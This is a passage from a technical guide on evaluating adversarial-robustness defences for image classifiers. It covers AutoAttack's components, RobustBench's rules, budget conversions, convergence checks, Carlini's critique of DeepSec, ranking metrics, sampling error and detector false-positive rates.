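Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4. The loss is $-3/6 = -0.5$. If the network multiplies its logits by 100, the loss stays at $-300/600 = -0.5$, but the probability of the correct class rises from about 0.95 to a value that rounds to 1 in floating point. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn.

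The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, as DeepFool does. It often works on networks with masked gradients. AutoAttack again targets nine classes, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It makes random changes, checks the classifier's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. The suite includes it mainly to catch defences that have disabled the other three.

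An image that the network still classifies correctly after every attack has been through 1,900 iterations of the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks, listed by designer, in Croce and Hein's tests at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
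| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Cross-entropy APGD, FAB and Square Attack each fail badly on at least one network. APGD with DLR is the most dependable, and was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any of the 49 networks. Square Attack is usually the weakest on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest on Xiao and colleagues' network and on almost all the MNIST networks.

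Croce and Hein use a modified suite for randomised defences. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack averages 20 sets of scores. The suite omits FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw often restores the correct label. This version gave lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

### What RobustBench excludes and flags

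RobustBench has three rules for the defences it accepts. Croce and colleagues give a reason for each:

- The network must generally have a gradient that is not zero. Without one, an evaluator has to use weaker gradient-free attacks or BPDA, and BPDA is hard to standardise because the right substitute varies between defences.
- The network must give the same output every time. EOT may not be enough to attack a random defence, and robust accuracy itself needs a new definition if the label of an image can change between runs.
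- The network must not solve an optimisation problem for each image, because computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

Applying these rules to the defences in a typical comparison gives the following result.

| Defence | Zero or missing gradient | Random | Optimises for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | No | No | No |
| Bit-depth reduction, JPEG | Yes | No | No |
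| Random cropping | No | Yes | No |
| Total-variation minimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image quilting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided denoiser | No | No | No |
| DiffPure | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | No | No | No |

Only median smoothing, the guided denoiser and adversarial training meet all three conditions. An evaluator can run AutoAttack on these in the usual way, but has to justify the choice of attack separately for each of the other defences. Those defences are not necessarily weak. Croce and colleagues say that randomness can improve robustness, and that they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test.

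AutoAttack also flags possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. At the time of the paper, Xiao and colleagues' network was the only leaderboard entry with this flag. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.2 points is 20 images, but on the 512 images that evaluators often use for diffusion models, it is about one. With so few images, it is better to look at every image on which only Square Attack succeeded.

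### Choosing the norms

Carlini and colleagues say that an attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the norm and budget that the defence is claimed to resist. Results from outside those limits can still be useful, but they don't test that claim. This rule is hard to apply when comparing different kinds of defence, because adversarial training usually has a stated norm and budget, while many input transformations have neither.

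The simplest solution is to give each norm its own columns and to say which norm each adversarially trained model was trained for. AutoAttack can cover both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ columns. An $L_0$ column needs other attacks, but it is worth including when the table has both median smoothing and bit-depth reduction, because static $L_0$ attacks affect these two defences so differently. For $L_1$, where the limit is on the sum of all the changes, Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with an attack by Chen and colleagues. Croce and colleagues list $L_0$, $L_1$ and combinations of several norms as possible additions to RobustBench.

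If a defence is claimed to improve robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing it with small rotations and shifts of the image. An evaluator can try many of these one by one without a gradient, so gradient masking can't interfere.

### Choosing the budgets

The perturbation budget should be small enough that the image's correct label stays the same. RobustBench uses $L_\infty$ 8/255 and $L_2$ 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and $L_\infty$ 4/255 on ImageNet. Using these values makes the results for adversarially trained models easy to check against published ones.

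One budget per norm is not enough to detect a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no defence can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is above chance, the attack has failed.

Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, produce the whole curve in one run because they find a separate distance for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes ensembles of such attacks. With PGD, the evaluator can run the attack once per budget or do a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

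### Converting between units

Comparing a new result with an old one often means converting between norms. A 224×224 colour image has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. If every value changes by 8/255, the $L_2$ norm of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} = 388.0 \times 0.0314 = 12.2.$$

Guo and colleagues divide the $L_2$ norm of the change by that of the original image. If the image has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, its norm is $388.0 \times 0.5 = 194.0$, and the ratio is $12.2/194.0 = 0.063$. The table converts some common budgets in the same way.

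| Budget | Uniform change, in levels out of 255 | $L_2$ norm | Guo and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 0.031 |
| $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 0.063 |
| $L_2$ 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.015 |
| Normalised 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.010 |
| Normalised 0.06 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 0.060 |

Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network at an $L_2$ budget of 3. Guo and colleagues' main comparison used 0.06 of the image's own $L_2$ norm, which allows almost four times as much change for a typical image.

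The values in the $L_2$ column depend on image size. For the 299×299 images that Inception networks usually take, a change of 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of 16.2 instead of 12.2. The normalised measure stays at 0.063 because the size cancels out, but it depends on brightness. For a darker image with a root-mean-square value of 0.3, it would be 0.105.

These conversions do not make the budgets interchangeable. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 12.2 could turn 49 black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 would not allow. Every change within $L_\infty$ 8/255 is also within $L_2$ 12.2, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at the $L_2$ budget than at the $L_\infty$ budget.

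### Steps, restarts and losses

For $L_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. They see little reason to stop at 100, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They mention one attack that needed a million. They also recommend random starting points, and say that earlier work found using at least ten to be effective.

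The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven different step sizes, and its loss tended to level off below APGD's. An evaluator who doubled the number of steps might see no change and conclude that the attack had converged, even though a different step size would have made it stronger.

The choice of loss can affect an attack's strength more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under the PGD version that was most often the strongest was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by four to five percentage points, and changing the step-size rule lowered it by one to two.

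Targeted attacks can also do better than untargeted ones, even when any wrong label counts as success. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted APGD with DLR reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the targeted version reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five, which may explain a little of the gap.

### Gradient-free and transferred attacks

Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one gradient-free attack that uses the classifier's scores and one that uses only its final label. Label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack need many more queries, but they are harder for a defence to disrupt by accident. Black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries, so AutoAttack's Square Attack, which uses 5,000, is a fairly light test. Existing gradient-free attacks also do poorly against randomised defences, so their failure there is weak evidence of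 robustness.

A transferred attack uses images made on another network. It is useful against gradient masking because it doesn't need the defended network's gradient. For an input transformation, the obvious source is the undefended classifier behind it, so the images from a static comparison can be reused. As in a static comparison, the images should be high-confidence, and it helps to attack several source networks at once.

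The best network for generating transfer attacks depends on the defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a strong adversarially trained network, but Croce and colleagues later found that images made on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones. They transfer well to other robust networks. An ordinary network is therefore the better first choice for attacking transformations and denoisers, while the adversarially trained defence should also be tested on images made on another adversarially trained network.

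### Checking that an attack has converged

Most of the checks need only a small sample of images. An evaluator can go through them in this order:

1. Run the attack on the undefended classifier. It should succeed on almost every image at the standard budget.
2. If the defence is random, fix one random draw and attack that version. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the reason. Once it succeeds, restore the randomness gradually.
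3. Plot accuracy against the number of steps, and keep doubling the steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Repeat the test with several step sizes and starting points.
5. For a random defence, also double the number of draws that the attack averages at each step.
6. Compare the results image by image. There should be very few images on which a gradient-free or transferred attack succeeds and the gradient attack fails.

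Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new adaptive attack on a defence already known to be weak. If the attack can't break that defence, its failure against other defences is little evidence that they are robust. They also warn that their checklist is not a guarantee, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item.

### The dispute over DeepSec

DeepSec shows that a large, uniform comparison can go wrong. Ling and colleagues presented it in 2019 as a platform for testing many attacks and defences through one interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that DeepSec's results were fundamentally flawed.

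Carlini's first objection is that DeepSec computed its attacks on undefended networks and replayed the images on the defended ones. DeepSec called this setting "non-adaptive and white-box", but a white-box attack has to run on each defended network, even if the attacker does not modify the attack. Carlini accepts that DeepSec's results may provide some information about how well attacks transfer. The main tables in Xu et al. and Guo et al. have the same limitation.

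The second objection is that the attack code was too weak. These are percentage success rates on MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 for every attack except JSMA.

| Attack | DeepSec | Carlini's comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4 | 66, from his own code |
| BIM | 75.6 | 100, from earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4 | 100, from earlier work |
| JSMA | 76 | 95, from CleverHans |

Chance does not explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DeepSec's code 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average. That much variation would also make many of the smaller differences DeepSec reported between attacks meaningless, and DeepSec gave no error bars.

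DeepSec's version of PGD adversarial training also differed from the original. It trained on clean images as well as adversarial ones, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above this version, which contradicted earlier results.

DeepSec's budgets and scoring caused further problems. On CIFAR-10, it used $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual one, and some of its other tests went as high as 0.6. It averaged results over different attacks and norms. It also tested each defence only on images that had fooled the undefended network, so the number of images varied between attacks. One attack fooled the adversarially trained network on 39% of 134 images (about 52), while a stronger one fooled it on 16.3% of 1,000 (163), so the percentages made the weaker attack look stronger.

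Some of these objections are matters of degree. Testing a defence in a norm it does not claim to resist is acceptable if the table is labelled accordingly, as Carlini acknowledges. The errors in the code are harder to excuse, and he found at least one significant flaw in each of the four attacks and the one defence he examined. Croce and colleagues later repeated his criticisms of the averages, the norms and the budgets when explaining the design of RobustBench.

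### Automating the choice of attacks

If software could design the adaptive attacks, the results would depend less on the evaluator. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) treats an adaptive attack as a combination of reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. The tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of the 24 defences tested, and was about as strong or slightly stronger on the other 14. This contradicts the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all, although the search can find only combinations of the parts its designers included.

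*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds its attack suite by automatically selecting a combination of AutoAttack's components. Croce and Hein had chosen AutoAttack's original combination by hand.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It runs many attacks on the same networks, records the best result at each budget and scores each attack by how close it comes to that combined curve. This is a useful way to choose a core suite, but the curve is only as good as the best attack in the collection. If every attack fails against a defence for the same reason, they can all still score well. The paper also reports faults in the code of many attacks that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all, so the problem Carlini found in DeepSec is not unusual.

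Language models may eventually do some of the work of tailoring attacks to each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on such models could break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. These figures date from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Evaluators who use such an agent still have to run the convergence checks on its attacks, because an agent's failed attack is no better evidence of robustness than a person's.

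## Choosing the metric and working out the ranking

An attack suite produces a grid of results showing whether each defence classified each image correctly under each attack and budget. A metric reduces the grid to one number or curve per defence. Two evaluators with identical grids can publish opposite rankings if they use different metrics.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

For $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, robust accuracy under an attack $a$ at one budget is

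$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[g(a(x_i)) = y_i\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The images that the classifier got wrong before the attack also count as errors, so the figure mixes ordinary mistakes with damage from the attack. It also gives no information about other budgets.

Attack success rate needs a stated denominator. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the number of successes by the number of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For targeted attacks, it divides the number of images given the target label by the number of all test images. If an untargeted attack never turns a wrong label into a correct one, its success rate is 1 minus the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy.

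The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Dong and colleagues ran DeepFool at 8/255 on two CIFAR-10 defences. Random self-ensemble, which averages predictions over noise added inside the network, kept 35.9% accuracy. Convex, a training method with a mathematical guarantee, kept 32.9%. Their clean accuracies were 86.1% and 66.3%, so DeepFool succeeded on about 58% of the images that random self-ensemble had labelled correctly and 50% of those that Convex had. Convex therefore does worse on robust accuracy but better on attack success rate, because it labelled fewer images correctly before the attack.

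### Mean and median distance

An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives a distance for each image. A few very large distances can dominate the mean, and the evaluator has to decide how to count images where the attack finds nothing. Suppose the attack succeeds at a distance of 0.2 on 90 images and fails on ten. If the evaluator leaves out those ten, the mean is 0.2, the same as if the attack had succeeded at 0.2 on all 100.

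The median avoids this problem as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images, because the evaluator can treat each failure as an infinite distance. If images misclassified from the start have a distance of zero, the median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. It doesn't show how accuracy changes at smaller or larger budgets.

### Accuracy as a curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting robustness against the budget instead of choosing one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) showed how much the choice of budget matters. These are its CIFAR-10 results for small networks under $L_\infty$ attacks, converted from error to accuracy in per cent. Margin regularisation pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

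| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10. Of 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 used only one budget.

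Testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, it is possible to construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second. A curve covering all budgets can also show when a network has been trained too narrowly for one of them. Two of their curves changed slope near the training budget, which could mean that training had moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance.

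An accuracy curve built from each image's smallest adversarial distance can never rise as the budget grows, so it would hide a faulty attack that succeeds less often at larger budgets. Carlini found such a fault in DeepSec, where an MNIST attack succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. Running the attack separately at a few budgets is a useful check.

The area under an accuracy curve summarises the curve in one number, which equals the mean distance if images misclassified from the start count as zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models that start from different levels. Averaging only over images that were classified correctly before the attack removes this dependence, but has the same drawback as attack success rate.

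*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes a Defense Optimality Index instead. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any defence in the comparison achieved, and these distances give the curve of an imaginary best defence. The index measures how close each real defence is to that curve. It doesn't require choosing a budget, but the scores depend on which defences are compared.

### One MNIST table, four rankings

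How the attacks are combined can matter just as much. These are Xu and colleagues' MNIST results for three filters, in per cent, from 100 images per attack.

| Attack | 1-bit | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92 | 61 | 59 |
| BIM | 87 | 16 | 14 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$, next | 100 | 70 | 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$, least likely | 100 | 55 | 46 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, next | 83 | 51 | 51 |
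| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, least likely | 66 | 35 | 53 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$, next | 0 | 39 | 67 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$, least likely | 0 | 36 | 59 |
| JSMA, next | 50 | 62 | 82 |
| JSMA, least likely | 49 | 56 | 79 |

Four reasonable summaries put the filters in four different orders:

| Summary | 1-bit | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten attacks | 62.7 | 48.1 | 55.3 | 1-bit, 3×3, 2×2 |
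| Mean of $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks | 88.0 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 1-bit, 2×2, 3×3 |
| Mean of $L_0$ attacks | 24.8 | 48.3 | 71.8 | 3×3, 2×2, 1-bit |
| Lowest score | 0 | 16 | 14 | 2×2, 3×3, 1-bit |

The overall mean describes an attacker who picks one of the ten attacks at random for each image. Carlini criticised DeepSec's averages because no real attacker would choose this way. The mean also depends on how many attacks of each type the suite contains. If the suite had six $L_0$ attacks instead of four, and each filter's average score on them stayed the same, the 3×3 filter would lead the 1-bit filter by 58.0% to 56.4%.

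The lowest score is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it should cover only attacks the attacker is allowed to use. The 1-bit filter's lowest score is zero because of $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels drastically. Against the $L_\infty$ attacks, its lowest score is 87%, compared with 16% and 14% for the median filters. Evaluators should therefore find the worst case within each norm first, and combine norms only if the attacker can choose among them.

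In *Auto-ART*, the average accuracy of ten RobustBench models across several norms was 12.3 points below their $L_\infty$ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks were consistently least accurate under $L_1$ attacks.

### The lowest column and the per-image worst case

An attacker can use a different attack on each image. The per-image worst case allows for this by counting an image as correct only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does. For a set of attacks $A$,

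$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\bigl[g(a(x_i))=y_i\bigr] \;\le\; \min_{a \in A} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[g(a(x_i))=y_i\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the lowest column in the table. The two sides can be far apart, as in this invented example with four images and two attacks, where a 1 means that the defence gave the correct label.

| Image | Defence A, attack 1 | Defence A, attack 2 | A, both | Defence B, attack 1 | Defence B, attack 2 | B, both |
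|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Defence A's lowest accuracy under either attack alone is 50%, which is better than Defence B's 25%. But an attacker who can try both attacks on each image fools Defence A on every image, while Defence B still classifies one correctly.

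In the MNIST table, the 1-bit filter's worst case must be 0%. The worst case could be between 0% and 16% for the 2×2 median, and between 0% and 14% for the 3×3 median. Ranking them requires the results for each image, so evaluators should save and publish these.

### Sampling error

Even an exact per-image score is only an estimate, because the evaluator tested a sample of images. A score of 16% on 100 images has a 95% interval of about 10% to 24%, so the gap between 16% and 14% doesn't show which filter is better. Both scores come from BIM on the same 100 images, so a more sensitive test can compare the filters using only the images on which they disagree. Even if they disagreed on only two images and the 2×2 filter was right on both, chance alone would produce a split that uneven half the time.

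The table gives the approximate 95% margin in percentage points for different sample sizes.

| Test images | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.2 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 |

Averaging the results of ten attacks on the same 100 images is less precise than averaging results on 1,000 different images, because an image that is easy for one attack is often easy for the others. To estimate the error of such an average, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 100 images from the sample with replacement, keep all ten results for each image drawn, and recalculate the average.

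Testing on more images doesn't correct for a weak attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computing time by using 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, cutting the attack from 100 steps to 40, and leaving out FAB. The smaller sample adds a random error of about two points either way. The shorter attack can only make the defences look stronger, and the paper acknowledges that it misses some borderline images.

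### Dong and colleagues' curves

Dong and colleagues compared defences, including input transformations, by plotting curves of accuracy against perturbation budget and against attack strength (the number of steps or queries). They tested 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. Their white-box attacks used BPDA or EOT where a defence required it.

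These are the CIFAR-10 results for white-box BIM with 20 steps. DeepDefense adds a penalty during training, and ADP trains three networks to make different predictions.

| Model | Clean (%) | Median $L_\infty$ distance | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 0.002 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 0.030 | 48.3 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 0.037 | 56.8 |
| Convex | 66.3 | 0.016 | 34.3 |
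| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 0.018 | 23.5 |
| ADP | 94.1 | 0.008 | 12.2 |
| JPEG | 80.9 | 0.008 | 3.2 |
| DeepDefense | 79.7 | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Half of the 28 pairs of models change order between clean images and a budget of 8/255. PGD training and TRADES change order twice as the budget grows. PGD training is ahead on clean images, but TRADES is ahead at 8/255. Dong and colleagues report that TRADES is still ahead at 0.05 but behind at 0.15.

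Their figures also show that some accuracy curves cross at nonzero perturbation budgets. If one model has the larger median distance but the lower accuracy at 8/255, the two curves must cross between 8/255 and the medians. The table lists every such case for untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Each arrow points from the model that is more accurate at smaller budgets to the one that is more accurate at larger budgets. MIM and DIM are variants of BIM designed to transfer better, while NES, SPSA and NATTACK use only the classifier's scores. "Self-ensemble" is short for random self-ensemble.

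| Attack | Crossings |
|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | Self-ensemble → Convex, JPEG |
| White-box BIM and MIM | Self-ensemble → Convex |
| White-box DeepFool | ADP → Convex |
| Transferred FGSM | ADP → undefended, PGD training; DeepDefense and self-ensemble → Convex |
| Transferred BIM | ADP → undefended, PGD training; undefended → PGD training; DeepDefense, self-ensemble and JPEG → Convex; JPEG → DeepDefense |
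| Transferred MIM | Undefended → PGD training; DeepDefense, self-ensemble and JPEG → Convex; JPEG → self-ensemble |
| Transferred DIM | ADP → undefended, PGD training, TRADES; undefended → PGD training, TRADES; DeepDefense, self-ensemble and JPEG → Convex |
| NES and SPSA | Undefended and DeepDefense → JPEG |
| NATTACK | None |

That makes 33 crossings, 24 of them under transferred attacks. Four depend on gaps of 0.1 points (ten images) at 8/255, so sampling error could explain them. The undefended network does well against transferred attacks probably because the images were made on a TRADES-trained network, and images made on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones.

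The type of attack also changes the ranking. At 8/255, random self-ensemble has the highest accuracy of the eight models under NES (79.7%), because its random predictions disrupt the attack's gradient estimate, but its accuracy is 23.5% under BIM. JPEG scores 0.0% under NATTACK, lower than under any of the white-box attacks, which suggests that a better white-box attack was possible.

On ImageNet, a PGD-trained network with denoising layers did best against white-box attacks, and the two randomised defences did best in most tests against query-only attacks. JPEG and bit-depth reduction improved slightly on the undefended Inception-v3. JPEG lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 77.3%, a much smaller loss than on CIFAR-10, while bit-depth reduction lowered it to 61.8%.

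*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong et al., 2020, conference version) also recommends robustness curves. There is a strong case for plotting accuracy against budget, but the curve against attack strength needs more care. Dong et al. consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after ten. This difference matters if an online service limits queries. An attacker who has the model can run more steps, so for white-box attacks the curve is mainly useful for checking that accuracy has stopped falling.

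### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues' detector rejects an image if any filter changes the classifier's output by more than a threshold. They used half of the data to set the threshold, aiming to reject at most 5% of clean images, and measured the detection rate on the other half.

| Dataset | Successful attacks detected (%) | Failed attacks detected (%) | Clean images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
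| MNIST | 98.15 | 20.00 | 3.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53 | 22.22 | 4.93 |
| ImageNet | 85.94 | 25.00 | 8.33 |

The ImageNet detector rejected more than 8% of clean images despite the 5% target, so a comparison has to include the measured false-positive rate as well as the target. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, the MNIST detector would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 400 clean images.

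Detection rates and robust accuracy can't go in the same column, because a filter can detect an adversarial image without restoring the correct label. The 1-bit filter has 0% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ attack aimed at the next class, but it detects 55.6% of the successful images because it often changes the classifier's output enough to trigger detection. Robust accuracy is also calculated over all 100 images, while the published detection rates for this attack are consistent with a denominator of 45. With that denominator, the 95% interval for the 55.6% rate is about 41% to 69%.

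Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate of their detector, feature squeezing, to 0.40% on MNIST to match another detector, MagNet, its detection rate fell from 98.15% to 78.75%, while MagNet's was 95.61%. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing detected 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Feature squeezing's area on MNIST was 99.44%, despite its much lower detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.40%.

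The budget matters for detectors too. When Xu and colleagues ran He et al.'s adaptive attack against their MNIST detector, it succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the changes and on 1% after they clipped the changes to 0.3. But the attack had not searched for solutions within that limit, and the largest change in each successful image averaged 0.79. An attack designed for a budget of 0.3 might do much better.

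An evaluator can compare a detector with other defences by reporting how often the whole system labels an image correctly, labels it wrongly or rejects it, with separate figures for clean and attacked images. An attack succeeds only if the system accepts the image and labels it wrongly.

### Clean accuracy and running time

Clean accuracy should have its own column beside robust accuracy, and both should come from the same version of the defence with the same settings. In Dong and colleagues' BIM results, ADP, PGD training and TRADES are the only defences that no other defence matches or beats on both measures. JPEG scores lower than all three on both.

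Choosing among the remaining defences depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of images is attacked, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

On these figures, ADP is ahead of PGD training until attacks make up about 16% of the images, and PGD training is ahead of TRADES until they make up about 22%. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally serious and that BIM represents the real attacker, so the table should show both accuracies even if the evaluator also gives a combined score.

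Scores that combine measures on a common scale can be unstable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked many image classifiers on several qualities, including robustness. When it switched to AutoAttack, average robust accuracy across the models fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The adversarially trained models were then so far above the average that robustness dominated the combined ranking, and the top five models were all adversarially robust.

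The useful running times are the time to classify one image and the one-off time to train the defence. Adversarial training adds only to the training time. Xu and colleagues' 1-bit filter adds almost nothing to either time, but their CIFAR-10 detector needs four passes through the classifier because it compares the original image with three filtered versions. ADP needs one pass through each of its three networks.

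Evaluators should time every defence on the same hardware with the same batch size, and report the result as a multiple of the undefended classifier's time. For randomised defences, the timing must include as many draws per image as the accuracy test used. Attack time belongs in a separate column, because it measures how much computation the evaluation needs. He et al.'s adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack, but an attacker with one valuable target could wait that long.

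## Checking a published comparison

A reader can check much of a comparison without rerunning it. These eight checks need only the paper:

1. Every defence protects the same network and classifies the same images.
2. The paper gives the settings of every defence, and the rivals' settings are reasonable for the data.
3. The attacker computed the images on the whole defended system, with a gradient that suits each defence.
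4. More steps, restarts or random draws no longer lower the scores.
5. The budget has a norm, a number and a scale.
6. The strongest rivals have no empty cells.
7. The test set is large enough for the gaps on which the conclusions depend.
8. The headline figure is the lowest one that the attacks achieved, not an average or a favourable row.

Readers can also check for impossible results, such as a network that is more accurate under attack than on clean images. They can work out the size of the test set from the reported percentages. With 189 images, for example, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/189, or about 0.53 percentage points.

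### DRIFT

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) describe a defence that passes each image through one of four small filters, picked at random. They train the filters so that the classifier's gradients through different filters point in different directions while its predictions stay the same. An attacker who averages the gradients across filters should then get a poor compromise.

The figures here are from the September 2025 preprint. The paper compares DRIFT with JPEG, DiffPure, adversarial training and BaRT, which applies several randomly chosen image operations in a row. It uses ImageNet with two convolutional networks (ResNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and two vision transformers (DeiT-S and ViT-B/16), which process an image as a set of patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 40 steps of PGD at 4/255.

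| Defence | Attack | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | BPDA and EOT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BaRT | BPDA and EOT | 6.0 | 11.23 | 5.2 | 7.31 |
| Adversarial training | EOT | 16.32 | 2.4 | NA | NA |
| DiffPure | EOT | 36.43 | NA | 37.55 | NA |
| DiffPure | BPDA and EOT | NA | NA | NA | NA |
| DRIFT | EOT | 53.78 | 50.40 | 48.15 | 56.74 |
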